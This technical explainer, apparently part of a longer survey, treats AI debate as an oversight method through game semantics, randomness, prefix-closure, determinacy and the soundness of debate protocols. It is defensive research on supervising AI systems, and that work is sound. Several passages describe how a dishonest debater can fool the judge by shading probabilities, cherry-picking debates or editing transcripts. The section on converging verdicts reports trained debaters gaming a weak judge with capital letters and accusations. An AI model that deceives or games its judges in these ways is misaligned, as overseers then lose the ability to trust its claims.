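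Whether numerical variation violates determinism depends on what counts as a position. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server is deterministic, because the same set of requests always produces the same outputs. In game semantics, however, a position contains only the moves of the game, not other users' requests. The debater can therefore give different replies at the same position, which violates determinism even though nothing happens by chance. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty describe the variation as "a small set of arithmetic paths" rather than noise.

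A protocol can also include random steps that are not moves by either debater, such as the draws in Irving's published code. A debater that has exactly one reply to each result of a draw is still deterministic, but a strategy and a counter-strategy can then produce several plays, depending on the draws. A judge who might rule differently on the same transcript does not violate determinism either, since the verdict comes after the last move, but such a judge can make an otherwise certain win only probable.

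Hydari and Iqbal explain that fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, makes a model's output deterministic if the model, its input, the decoding method and the arithmetic also stay the same. Fixing the seed does not fix the arithmetic, which users of a commercial service usually can't control. Even with a fixed seed, the output can change if the debater consults a web page that changes between runs.

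LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a server that combines routines unaffected by batch size with a new sampling method. The method computes a random amount for each token from the seed, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. With the right distribution of random amounts, this gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling, but the same input and seed always produce the same token, even above temperature 0. In one test with greedy decoding, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and always one in deterministic mode. Deterministic mode was about 34% slower on average.

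| Source of randomness | Does it violate determinism? | Does a fixed seed remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tokens | Yes | Yes, if the arithmetic is also reproducible |
| Numerical variation | Yes, if a position contains only the debate | No |
| Random steps in the protocol | No | Only if the protocol's own generator has a fixed seed |
| A judge who varies | No | Not if the judge is a person |

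On such a server, each seed fixes one pure strategy for the sampled debater. Drawing a new seed before each debate and keeping it to the end gives a mixed strategy. Using the same seed for every debate restores determinism, but any test then covers only one of the many pure strategies the model could play. To evaluate a model, Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging many sampled runs and reporting error bars, or using 32-bit arithmetic for a single greedy run.

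### Random strategies in game semantics

The simplest way to allow random choices in game semantics is to delete the determinism clause and let the set of plays contain several replies at one position, but this loses information. Suppose one Bob always answers x2 with y2, while another sometimes answers y2 and sometimes stays silent. Both have the same set of plays, even though the second Bob sometimes lets Alice's mistake pass, because the set records that y2 can follow x2 but not that silence can too. The same problem arises with a program that might run forever without answering. *A Fully Abstract Game Semantics for Finite Nondeterminism* (Harmer and McCusker, 1999) therefore lets a strategy choose between moves, but also records where the strategy might fail to respond.

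A set of plays can also be too crude a description of a strategy when the player consults only part of the play. Game semantics calls a strategy innocent if its reply depends only on the moves relevant at that point, which form the player's view. The views in a deterministic innocent strategy determine it completely. Tsukada and Ong (2014), in *Innocent Strategies are Sheaves over Plays*, use a pair of small programs to show that this is no longer true when choices are random.

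In terms of debate, their example is like asking Bob the same yes-or-no question twice when his view contains only the current question. One Bob tosses a coin each time, while another tosses it once and gives the same answer both times. Only the first can answer "yes" and then "no", but their views don't distinguish them, since each might answer a single question either way. Tsukada and Ong distinguish them by giving each play a set of possible internal states. The Bob who tosses once has two states from the start, one for each result, while a deterministic strategy never has more than one.

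Kuhn's result does not cover this example because Bob does not remember his first answer. The same situation arises in cross-examination, a form of debate in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* in which separate copies of a debater answer questions without communicating. This is meant to make it hard for a liar to keep the copies' answers consistent. But an honest debater that samples its answers may also contradict itself, particularly on a question where it is unsure, and determinism protects it from this.

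Another approach, from *Probabilistic Game Semantics* (Danos and Harmer, 2000), gives each play a weight that measures how likely the strategy is to produce it, counting only the player's own choices. In the earlier example, where Alice says x1 with probability 0.9, the plays q x1 y1 and q x1 y2 both have weight 0.9 for her, because Bob chooses between y1 and y2. The probability of a play is the product of the two sides' weights. In the debate of six statements, each debater's weight for the most likely transcript is 0.9³, or 0.729, and the product is again 0.53. If the weights of all possible replies at a position add up to less than they should, the difference is the probability of silence.

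Danos and Harmer also prove that every probabilistic strategy is the composite of a deterministic strategy and a two-sided die. All the randomness can therefore be in one separate component, which the strategy consults as it would another player. *On Higher-Order Cryptography (Long Version)* (2020) builds this separation into its definitions. Its strategies are deterministic functions, and a probabilistic program is a strategy for a larger game that includes a source of random bits. A seeded language model has the same structure, with its random number generator as the die.

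These extensions keep composition, but a strategy is no longer just a set of plays, and two probabilistic strategies produce a distribution over plays rather than exactly one play. The question is then how high a probability of winning a player can guarantee against every counter-strategy, rather than whether the player always wins.

### When a debater needs to be random

In a finite debate where the sides alternate and each sees everything, random choices bring no advantage. One can show this by backward induction, which means working backwards from the end. At the last turn, the speaker knows the whole transcript, and each possible statement gives some probability of winning. If one statement would win with probability 0.7 and another with 0.4, choosing between them by a coin toss wins with probability 0.55. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the speaker loses nothing by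 always making the better statement. The same reasoning then applies to the turn before, and so on back to the opening.

Backward induction gives each side a pure strategy that guarantees as much as any random strategy could. The argument still works if the judge's verdict varies or the protocol includes random draws, because the value of each statement is then an average over what may follow. In the game with four complete plays, Bob would answer x2 with y2, so Alice says x1.

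Simultaneous statements undermine the argument for deterministic play. In the matching game, for example, a debater with a predictable answer always loses to an opponent who knows it. Irving and colleagues mention another exception that arises when a model of limited capacity can't tell two positions apart, even though the transcript shows the difference. The model must then treat them alike, so a game with full information behaves like one with hidden information. The debaters also can't see each other's reasoning, and Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater the other's internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output) from earlier turns. They expect this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

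Sampling also helps in training, where a debater has to try different statements to learn which ones win. LMSYS keeps random variation for this reason, even in its reproducible training runs.

### The stochastic simulation problem

Randomness is a more serious problem when it is part of the question. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about a long simulation in which a fixed rule determines each state from the previous one. As in the debate about prime numbers, the debaters keep halving the disputed stretch until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. If Alice's final result is false, at least one of her steps must be wrong.

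This no longer holds if each step includes noise. Consider a marker that starts at 0 and moves up or down by one with equal probability. After 20 steps, it has about an 18% chance of being back at 0 and about a one-in-a-million chance of being at 20. Suppose a dishonest Alice chooses the noise so that every move is up, and claims that the marker ended at 20. Bob can question any step, but the judge will see only a single move up, which is plausible on its own.

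One of several answers Irving and colleagues consider is to make the random seed part of the question, which makes the simulation deterministic. This solves the problem in theory, but the debaters would have to learn what a particular seed does after many steps. Irving and colleagues think this is probably unlearnable, especially if the system is chaotic.

Bob could instead point to a quantity that changes implausibly, because random fluctuations should largely cancel out. This works for the marker, where 20 moves up and none down look suspicious, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such evidence exists in general. Bob could also present a second plausible simulation with a very different result, but a dishonest Bob could attack a reasonable simulation in the same way. Irving and colleagues left the problem open.

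### The protocol of 2023

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a solution in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. At a random step, Alice states only how likely each result is, and the two debaters generate the result together instead of Alice choosing it.

The debate concerns a procedure of T steps, some of which consult human judgement. People may disagree, so the oracle that represents them gives random answers with fixed probabilities. Each step adds a bit, 1 or 0, to a record, and the last bit is the answer. Alice claims that the procedure answers 1 with a probability of at least 2/3. If she is wrong, the probability is below 1/3. Each step then has its own round:

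1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits on which it depends.
2. Each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1. Honest debaters draw theirs uniformly at random. The numbers come from separate copies of the debaters that cannot communicate, so neither side can adapt its number to the other's.
3. The protocol adds the two numbers and drops the whole part, so that 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
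4. The next bit is 1 if the result is no larger than Alice's stated probability, and 0 otherwise.
5. Bob accepts the round or stops the debate. If he is honest, he stops it when Alice's probability is too far from his own estimate.

If Bob stops the debate, the verifier queries the oracle on the disputed step many times and compares the share of 1s with Alice's figure. Bob wins if the two differ by more than a small tolerance, and otherwise Alice wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit determines the outcome.

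The sum in step 3 is uniformly random as long as at least one debater draws honestly. In the marker example, Alice should state a probability of one half for each move up. If she does, the marker reaches 20 about once in a million debates. If she claims 0.9 to push it upwards, Bob stops the debate, and the verifier finds that the true probability is close to one half.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* illustrates human judgement with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One step is to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes a study and states that three quarters of people would see such a flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

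Alice could still misstate every probability by so little that Bob couldn't prove the error. Over a long procedure, these errors might add up to a different answer. The protocol therefore assumes that the procedure is K-Lipschitz, meaning that if every probability in the oracle's answers changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kε.

K depends on the procedure. If the procedure has T questions and outputs 1 only if every reply is 1, K can be about as large as T, because small changes in each reply can add up. If it outputs one of the T replies at random, K is only about 1. The protocol's tolerances shrink as K grows, which keeps the effect of undetected shading on the final probability below 1/150.

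Under this assumption, the theorem guarantees that an honest Alice with a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5 whatever Bob does, and that a false claim wins with probability at most 2/5 against an honest Bob. The proof starts from the procedure's own probabilities, 2/3 for a true claim and 1/3 for a false one, then subtracts the chances of error from the first and adds them to the second. For a false claim, the procedure's 1/3 plus 1/150 for shading, 1/25 for bad estimates and 1/50 for wrong decisions comes to exactly 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap. If the right side wins each debate with probability 3/5, it wins a majority of 101 independent debates about 98% of the time.

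The number of questions to human judges grows with K², but not with the length of the procedure. The protocol therefore saves work only if K is well below the square root of T. Even for K = 1, by the paper's formulas, the verifier must draw about 20 million samples of the disputed step, because it has to detect differences of 1/600. The computer-checked version uses different constants, but any protocol that compares shares this closely would need very many raters.

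The honest debaters must also estimate each probability themselves, so they must predict human judgements very accurately. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras concede that this requirement may overestimate AI systems' abilities.

In this protocol, determinism would harm the honest side. If Bob always supplies 0.7, Alice can supply 0.4 every time, which gives 0.1 and moves the marker up. She reaches 20 without misstating any probability, so Bob has nothing to object to. Backward induction does not rule this out, because the debaters choose their numbers without seeing each other's, as in the matching game.

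The computer-checked version avoids the difficulty by taking its random numbers from outside the debate. Neither debater then has to be unpredictable, because the randomness is part of the protocol, much as Danos and Harmer separate a strategy from its source of randomness.

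## Prefix-closure and the growing transcript

A debater makes its statements one at a time and can't take them back, so the transcript only grows. This alone makes the debater's set of plays prefix-closed, meaning that it contains every initial part of each play. This is true whether the debater samples its statements or always makes the same one in a given position.

To prove this, let f(p) be the set of statements the debater might make at position p, given the transcript so far. Let S be the set of legal plays in which every statement the debater makes at a position p is in f(p), whatever the opponent says.

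1. Take a play s in S and any initial part t of it. Since s is legal, t is legal too.
2. Each statement that the debater makes in t also occurs in s, after exactly the same earlier statements.
3. f allows that statement in s and depends only on the earlier statements, so f allows it in t as well.
4. Therefore t is in S.

The proof works for both good and bad debaters. Conversely, any non-empty set of plays that is both prefix-closed and receptive comes from such a rule. To recover the rule, let f(p) contain every statement that follows p in the set. Together, the two conditions describe a debater that chooses as it goes, without knowing what comes later or controlling what its opponent says.

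### Records that break the condition

A record of debates can fail to be prefix-closed if someone selects or changes its contents afterwards. In the game with four complete plays, Alice wins unless she says x2 and Bob replies y2. Suppose all four plays occur and a researcher keeps only the finished debates Alice won, so the record is {q x1 y1, q x1 y2, q x2 y1}. It contains no unfinished plays, so it is not prefix-closed.

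Adding the missing initial parts makes the record prefix-closed but still not receptive, because q x2 y2 is missing. No rule for Alice could produce this record, since the rule would have to stop Bob from giving his best reply. A model trained to imitate the record would again be a debater with a prefix-closed set of plays, but it would learn to say x2 a third of the time, with no sign that x2 can lose.

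Editing earlier statements also breaks the condition. Suppose Alice proposes Alaska as a holiday destination, Bob answers with Bali, and Alice then changes "Alaska" to "Hawaii" in the transcript. The transcript now shows Bob answering Hawaii with Bali, although he never had a chance to reply to Hawaii. The edit also hides the fact that Alice changed her answer, for which she should lose. If she instead adds her correction as a new statement, the transcript keeps growing and the judge can see the change.

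Another way to break the condition is to play several complete debates and submit only the best. Suppose Alice always says x2 and Bob replies y1 or y2 with equal probability, so she wins half of her debates. If she plays eight and shows the judge the one that suits her best, she loses only when Bob replies y2 in all eight, a 1 in 256 chance. Both debaters play as before, but in the submitted debates Bob almost always misses the refutation. Adding the initial parts makes this record prefix-closed too. If the record is long enough to include q x2 y2, it is also receptive, but Bob's replies still appear with the wrong probabilities.

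Alice could spend the same effort looking ahead. Before she speaks, she simulates eight replies to x1 and eight to x2. She wins every time with x1 and about half the time with x2, so she says x1, and the real Bob has no winning reply. This does not break prefix-closure, because the simulated replies only help her work out f(p) and never enter the transcript. The tree search in the MNIST experiment looked ahead this way.

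In *Conversation Games and a Strategic View of the Turing Test*, Aryan (2025) tested whether looking ahead helps a prosecutor win a simulated murder trial. GPT-4o played the prosecutor, the defence and the judge. One version of the prosecutor asked whatever question the model produced. Another simulated ten conversations before each turn and chose the question most likely to convince the judge. The planning prosecutor won 64 of 100 trials, and the other won 27 of 100. All the trials used the same fictional case, and the judge was instructed to look for guilt in vague answers about witnesses. The result therefore shows that planning helps persuade this judge, but it is little evidence of whether planning helps the judge reach the truth.

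In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) look ahead over a whole debate, which consists of a proposal, a critique and a rebuttal. They sample several candidates at each stage and assume that each side picks the one that is best for itself. This approximates training debaters against each other but takes less compute. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the critiques in the earlier study improved accuracy, but that optimising the critic added little.

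Kenton and colleagues train debaters using a method that starts from initial parts of debates. Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises her solution, and in a longer version Alice replies. For each problem, the method picks one of these turns at random and generates the earlier turns once. It then samples several statements for the chosen turn, completes a debate from each, and rewards the statements according to the judge's verdicts. These statements all follow the same transcript, so differences in their rewards don't come from the earlier turns.

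### What a debater sees

In general, a strategy may depend on the whole play so far. Harmer calls such strategies "strategies of total information". An innocent strategy depends only on the player's view, which leaves out part of the play according to a fixed rule.

In Harmer's games, every move except an opening move has a pointer to the earlier move it responds to. To find Player's view, one starts at the last move and works backwards. From a move by Player, one steps back to the move just before it. From a move by Opponent, one follows the pointer and drops the moves in between. The view is complete when one reaches an opening move.

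Suppose Alice proposes Alaska and Bob objects that it is too cold in February. Alice replies that the hotels are well heated. Bob then objects to Alaska again, saying that the beaches will be full of swimmers. This objection points back to Alice's proposal, so her view contains only the question, her proposal and the objection about swimmers. An innocent Alice can answer this objection, but she can't point out that it contradicts the one about the cold.

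Harmer describes two ways in which a strategy can fail to be innocent. In one example, the strategy counts how often a certain exchange has taken place and reports the number. The small language PCF can't express this, but a language with stored variables can. In another example, the view determines which move the strategy makes if it moves, but sometimes the strategy doesn't move because of something outside the view. A debater that gave up after the third objection, whatever the objection was, would behave like this.

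A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. If a debate outgrows the context, the system may drop the oldest statements. The debater then also replies to a view, but one that contains the most recent statements rather than the relevant ones.

Suppose that Alice can see the question and only the last two statements of this debate about the prime numbers below 10:

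1. Alice says that there are four, of which three are no larger than 5 and one is larger than 5.
2. Bob disputes either her count up to 5 or her count above 5.
3. Alice says, "My count is right."
4. Bob says, "Then list them."
5. Alice must list the primes in the part that Bob disputed, and nothing else.

The correct list is 2, 3 and 5 in one case and 7 in the other. But in both cases Alice sees only "My count is right" and "Then list them", so a deterministic Alice has to give the same reply both times. Whichever list she gives, she loses one of the two debates, even though her counts are correct. She would win both if she could read the whole transcript. If she picks a list at random, she can't guarantee more than an even chance of winning.

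Harmer's view would not cause this problem. Bob's request points to Alice's preceding statement, which answers his challenge, so the view includes the challenge. Alice could also avoid the problem by saying "My count up to 5 is right" at step 3, so that the information she needs is still in her context at step 5.

A summary of earlier turns serves the same purpose if it keeps the right details. The summary "Bob disputed one of the counts" would not help Alice, because it omits which count he disputed. A fixed method of summarising gives her a view in the same sense as before, since it turns each transcript into one shorter text. If a model writes the summary and samples its wording, the same transcript can produce different summaries and so different replies.

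A debater that reasons privately may have information that the transcript doesn't contain. The debaters trained by Kenton and colleagues reason before each statement, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees this reasoning. If a debater discards its reasoning after each turn, the reasoning is only a step in choosing the statement. If it keeps notes for later turns, it can reply differently to the same transcript depending on what its notes contain. These notes are like the internal states that Tsukada and Ong add to plays.

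Shortened contexts and private notes don't break prefix-closure, but they do change which strategies are available. A debater with a shortened context still chooses its next move based on the transcript so far, even if it ignores part of it. A debater with private notes still has to pass through every initial part of a debate before completing it. In the example about primes, a winning strategy exists for the full transcript but not for Alice's view of it.

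The judge may have a limited view too. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which a person can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory, such a judge can still settle very hard questions, just as an amateur can judge a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and then looking at the final score. They warn, however, that people may make more mistakes when judging this way.

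### How a debate ends

The rules must also specify which positions are final, since otherwise a transcript could be either a finished debate or the start of a longer one. The simplest solution is a fixed length, which prevents the debaters and the judge from changing where the debate ends. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave each debater three turns of up to 100 words.

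A debate may reach its length limit before it has resolved the question. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge should reward a debater who admits that the limit is too short and can justify the claim. In their example, a 100-step debate is about who would win a long game. Alice says the game will take too long to settle. The debaters then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her. If not, she has shown that the limit is too short. The judge has to demand this kind of proof because otherwise a debater could answer every question by claiming not to know.

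A debate can also end, like the holiday debate, when one side loses hope of changing the judge's mind and resigns. If resigning counts as a statement, the play that ends with it is one statement longer than the position before it, and prefix-closure still holds. If a debater resigns by falling silent, the transcript doesn't show whether the debater has given up or has yet to reply.

If a debate ends by resignation, the side that is behind decides when to stop, and it has the strongest reason to continue if it has anything left to say. However, a debater in a zero-sum game gains nothing by resigning, since it can hardly do worse by making another statement. The protocol therefore needs a limit on the debate's length or a penalty for each statement.

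In what Aryan calls a verdict game, the judge decides when to stop. In each stage, one player adds a statement of limited length to the conversation, and then the other does the same. A classifier, which stands for the judge, reads the whole conversation and returns 0, 1 or "continue". A 0 or 1 is a verdict and ends the game, while "continue" leads to another stage, up to a maximum number.

The plays of a verdict game are prefix-closed. A conversation can reach its fourth stage only if the classifier returned "continue" after each of the first three, so the first two stages also form a legal play. The stopping rule depends only on what the players have already said.

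By contrast, suppose a researcher runs six rounds, asks the judge for a verdict after each, and then counts only the verdict from the round in which the judge was most confident. This amounts to selecting from finished debates, because the debaters can't know after round three whether the debate is over when that depends on rounds four to six.

The rules must also specify who wins if the judge is still undecided at the limit. In Aryan's version of a trial, the defence then wins, which reflects the presumption of innocence. The game is finite because the number of stages and the length of the statements are limited. In principle, one can therefore solve it by working backwards from the end, but there are far too many possible statements to do so in practice.

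### Verdicts that change with each statement

Prefix-closure guarantees that the initial parts of a debate are plays, but not that the judge would give the same verdict on each of them. In the holiday debate, the leading side changes with every statement:

| Latest statement | Who leads |
|---|---|
| Alice: Alaska | Alice |
| Bob: Bali | Bob |
| Alice: the passport won't arrive in time for Bali | Alice |
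| Bob: an expedited passport takes only two weeks | Bob |

Alice leads at first only because hers is the only answer so far. If the debate stopped as soon as the judge felt sure, the verdict would depend on when that happened, so Irving and colleagues let it continue past that point.

One proposed test of whether debates converge is to ask the judge for an opinion after different statements and see how much it changes. By the end of a reasonably short debate, further arguments should no longer change the judge's mind. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side, debate is not working.

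A judge can pass this test and still be wrong. The verdict of a judge who never changes his mind converges at once, whatever the debaters say. The test also covers only the statements the debaters made, and a stronger debater might have found another that changed the verdict. Failing the test is more informative, because a judge who regularly changes sides after each statement could predict the next change and should already be allowing for it.

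Later studies have mostly compared debates of different lengths, which is a weaker test. Kenton and colleagues trained debaters on three versions of their game, in which the judge read Alice's solution alone, her solution with Bob's criticism, or both followed by her reply. They tracked how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth during training. When they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, each additional turn made the match more stable. Preliminary experiments with their standard judge showed no benefit from Alice's reply.

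This suggests that a stronger judge needs fewer turns, but each version had its own training run, and the debaters adapted to the length of the game. In the longest version with the weakened judge, for example, Alice learned to write in capital letters and accuse Bob in her reply. The experiment therefore does not show how the same judge would have assessed one debate at successive points.

*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) reports accuracy after one to five rounds of discussion between two language models. Final accuracy was highest, at 79.7%, after one round. In longer discussions, one of the models became less accurate, mainly because it stopped making progress. The models exchanged feedback rather than trying to defeat each other, so the result applies only partly to zero-sum debate.

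Carro and colleagues asked people for their answers before and after a debate, which measures the effect of the whole debate but not whether the last statements still changed anyone's mind. Their experiments with language models as judges also show why average accuracy can be a poor guide to convergence. They instructed some judges to hold a true general belief about the topic and others to hold a false one. The judges read a debate, answered a question about it, and then discussed it in groups of three before answering again.

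In groups of copies of the same model, 97.1% of the judges with the true belief and 3.9% of those with the false belief answered correctly after the debate. After the discussion, the figures were 84.7% and 15.3%. The average of the two figures hardly changed, from 50.5% to 50.0%, even though at least 12% of the judges with the true belief had changed their answer. A convergence test therefore has to follow each judge from one statement to the next, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

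## What the conditions guarantee when they hold

The conditions in the previous sections guarantee that each pair of strategies produces exactly one debate. If the debate also has a limited length and a fixed verdict, they guarantee that one side can win whatever the other does. A debate can meet all these conditions and still reward lies, because whether the honest side can win depends on the judge, the rules and the training.

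### Two strategies, one play

Abramsky and Jagadeesan find the play that results from two strategies by taking the plays that belong to both sets. In the game with four complete plays, suppose Alice uses her winning strategy, x1, and Bob always answers y2. As a counter-strategy that includes the question, Bob's set is

{empty, q, q x1, q x2, q x1 y2, q x2 y2}.

It has four plays in common with Alice's set: empty, q, q x1 and q x1 y2. Each adds one move to the play before it, so together they record a single debate. All four conditions contribute to this result:

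- Alternation means that only one side can add the next move.
- Determinism means that this side has at most one move to add. If Alice's set contained all eight positions, it would have both q x1 y2 and q x2 y2 in common with Bob's. These are two different debates with different winners.
- Prefix-closure means that the record has no gaps. If Alice's set lacked q x1, the common plays would jump from q to q x1 y2, and Bob would be answering a statement that Alice never made.
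- Receptivity means that the debate does not stop while a legal reply remains. Suppose Alice's set is {empty, q, q x2, q x2 y1}, which leaves out Bob's reply y2. The common plays then end at q x2, where it is Bob's turn. Under Abramsky and Jagadeesan's rule that whoever is due to move loses, Bob would lose even though his reply refutes x2.

For the general proof, suppose that two strategies share two plays that split at some position. Both strategies are prefix-closed, so each contains that position and both continuations. Alternation means that the same side makes both of the differing moves, so its strategy has two replies at one position, which determinism forbids. The common plays therefore form a single line. Receptivity ensures that this line ends only when the debate is over or a debater chooses silence.

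### Why one side can always win

Determinism is a property of a strategy, while determinacy is a property of a game and means that one side has a winning strategy. A debate is determined if it meets four requirements: its length has a limit, both debaters see every earlier statement, they alternate, and each complete transcript has one fixed winner. The proof uses backward induction again, but now each position gets a winner rather than a probability of winning:

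1. Label every complete transcript with the name of its winner.
2. Go back one statement. If Alice speaks at this position and at least one of her statements leads to a position labelled "Alice", label it "Alice". If all of them lead to "Bob", label it "Bob". Where Bob speaks, swap the names.
3. Repeat this until the opening position has a label.

Every position gets exactly one label. If the opening position is labelled "Alice", she can always move to another position labelled "Alice", and Bob can't move from any of these positions to one labelled "Bob". In the game with four complete plays, q x1 gets the label "Alice" because she wins after either reply, and q x2 gets the label "Bob" because he can win by replying y2. Alice can choose x1, so q gets the label "Alice".

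If the debaters speak simultaneously or can't see every earlier statement, there may be no sure win for either side, as in the matching game and the debate about the primes below 10.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, express determinacy in logical notation, where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for all". In a debate with two statements from each side, Alice has a winning strategy if

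∃a1 ∀b1 ∃a2 ∀b2: Alice wins.

There is an opening a1 such that, for every reply b1, there is a statement a2 that wins whatever Bob says last. To deny a formula like this, one swaps every ∃ with ∀ and denies the ending:

∀a1 ∃b1 ∀a2 ∃b2: Bob wins.

Bob has a winning strategy exactly when this holds. Either the first formula or its negation must be true, so one of the two debaters can always win.

These proofs don't assume that the judge's verdicts are true. If every verdict were reversed, the other side would win, but the debate would still be determined. It would also be determined if the judge always ruled for whoever made the shorter closing statement.

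The proof works backwards from the last move, so it does not cover debates that can go on forever. Gale and Stewart proved that an infinite game is still determined if one player's winning set is open, meaning that each of that player's wins is certain after finitely many moves. For example, Alice might win as soon as the judge declares himself convinced, while Bob wins if this never happens. Suppose Alice has no winning strategy. Whatever she says, Bob has a reply that still leaves her without one, since otherwise her statement would have started a winning strategy. If he always replies this way, the judge never declares himself convinced, and Bob wins. *Winning Criteria for Open Games* notes that Martin extended the theorem in 1975 to a much larger class of winning sets (the Borel sets), and that Gale and Stewart's result does not identify which player can win.

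### What a limited judge can decide

A judge who can check only simple claims can settle very hard questions if both debaters play perfectly. Irving and colleagues show this with three classes of yes-or-no problems from complexity theory:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.
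- NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes much longer.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program H. Each statement in the debate adds a quantifier to the question that H can settle:

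| Statements | What the debate decides | Class | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P | Learning from labelled examples |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Learning from ratings of one system's answers |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Games of two moves |
| Polynomially many | ∃x ∀y ∃z … H(q, x, y, z, …) | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

In a debate with one statement, Alice gives a proof and the judge checks it. With two statements, Bob can attack what she said, as in the two-move debate about holiday destinations. The 2018 theorem covers debates of polynomially many statements. For any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in such a debate gives the right answer.

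Irving and colleagues derive this from the textbook result that every PSPACE problem can take the form in the last row. Brown-Cohen and colleagues sketch a more direct proof. A computer with m bits of memory has about 2ᵐ possible memory states, so if it finishes, it does so within about 2ᵐ steps. Alice claims that it finishes with "yes" and states what its memory contains halfway through. The debaters then keep halving the disputed stretch, as in the debate about a long simulation, and after about m rounds they reach a single step that the judge can check.

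The converse also holds, because a computer with polynomial memory can work out who would win any such debate. It tries the transcripts one at a time, storing only the current one and the results so far at each position along it. Debate in this form therefore decides exactly the problems in PSPACE. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, trace the idea of powerful players convincing a polynomial-time judge back to 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues on alternating Turing machines. Cross-examination extends the power of debate to the class NEXP.

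The judge also needs to read only a small part of the debate. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice also writes out the judge's calculation, and Bob points to one operation that she got wrong. If the calculation has a million operations, the judge reads about 20 bits to learn which one Bob means, then three more for its two inputs and its result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for every problem that polynomial-length debates can decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. They also prove that the judge needs nearly that many if the answer depends on every bit of the question.

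These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call them analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They take the theorem to show that, at least in theory, the judge need not limit debate.

### Counting the primes from 0 to 15

Irving and colleagues' prime-counting debate illustrates the theorem. The six primes from 0 to 15 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. The debaters halve the disputed range as before, and Alice loses at once if her counts for the two halves don't add up to her previous claim.

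| Disputed range | Alice's claim | Her figures for the halves | True figures | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 8 to 11 |
| 8 to 11 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 8 to 9 |
| 8 to 9 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 9 |

Alice now has to claim that 9 is prime. The judge finds that 9 is 3 × 3 and rules for Bob. The judge has checked four sums and one number, and never needed to know how many primes there are.

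The table shows one play, but Bob's winning strategy works however Alice splits her figures. If she had claimed five primes in the lower half and two in the upper, he would have disputed the lower half. If she claims six from the start, she can give true figures in every round, and Bob cannot win.

Each round halves the range, so 16 numbers take four rounds and 2⁶⁴ numbers (about 18 quintillion) take 64. The number of steps in the best exact method known to Irving and colleagues is roughly the square root of the size of the range, or about four billion for 2⁶⁴ numbers. The debaters still have to know the true counts, but the judge only has to check 64 sums and one number.

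### Completeness and soundness

Determinacy guarantees that one side can win. Completeness and soundness also require that the right side wins. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* defines these two properties for a protocol that prescribes an honest strategy A for Alice, who defends the answer "yes", and an honest strategy B for Bob. Let L be the set of questions whose correct answer is "yes", and let c and s be numbers with 1 ≥ c > 1/2 > s ≥ 0.

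- Completeness c: if q is in L, then for every strategy B′ that Bob might use, A wins against B′ with probability at least c.
- Soundness s: if q is not in L, then for every strategy A′ that Alice might use, A′ wins against B with probability at most s.

The honest strategies must run within a set time, but the dishonest ones have no time limit. If c = 1 and s = 0, Alice has a winning strategy for every question in L and Bob has one for every other question, so each debate is determined and the winner depends only on the truth. The prime-counting debate meets this standard if Bob can always tell which half is false.

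Suppose Bob can't tell and tosses a coin in each round. An honest Alice still always wins, so completeness is 1. If Alice falsely claims seven primes, Bob reaches a false claim about a single number with probability at least 1/16. She can win with probability up to 15/16, so the protocol is not sound. But if the debaters repeat the debate 11 times and Alice has to win every time, a dishonest Alice's chance of winning falls to (15/16)¹¹, or about 0.49, while an honest Alice still always wins. With 64 rounds per debate, Bob's chance of reaching such a false claim could be as low as one in 18 quintillion per debate, and repetition would be impractical.

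Soundness requires a single strategy for Bob that works against everything a dishonest Alice might do. Li and colleagues contrast this with a weaker guarantee, in which Bob can beat each of Alice's dishonest strategies but may need a different strategy each time. The two guarantees are equivalent when each side may use any strategy and the game is determined, meaning that one side has a winning strategy. If each of Alice's strategies loses to some strategy of Bob's, she has no winning strategy, so Bob must have one that beats all of hers.

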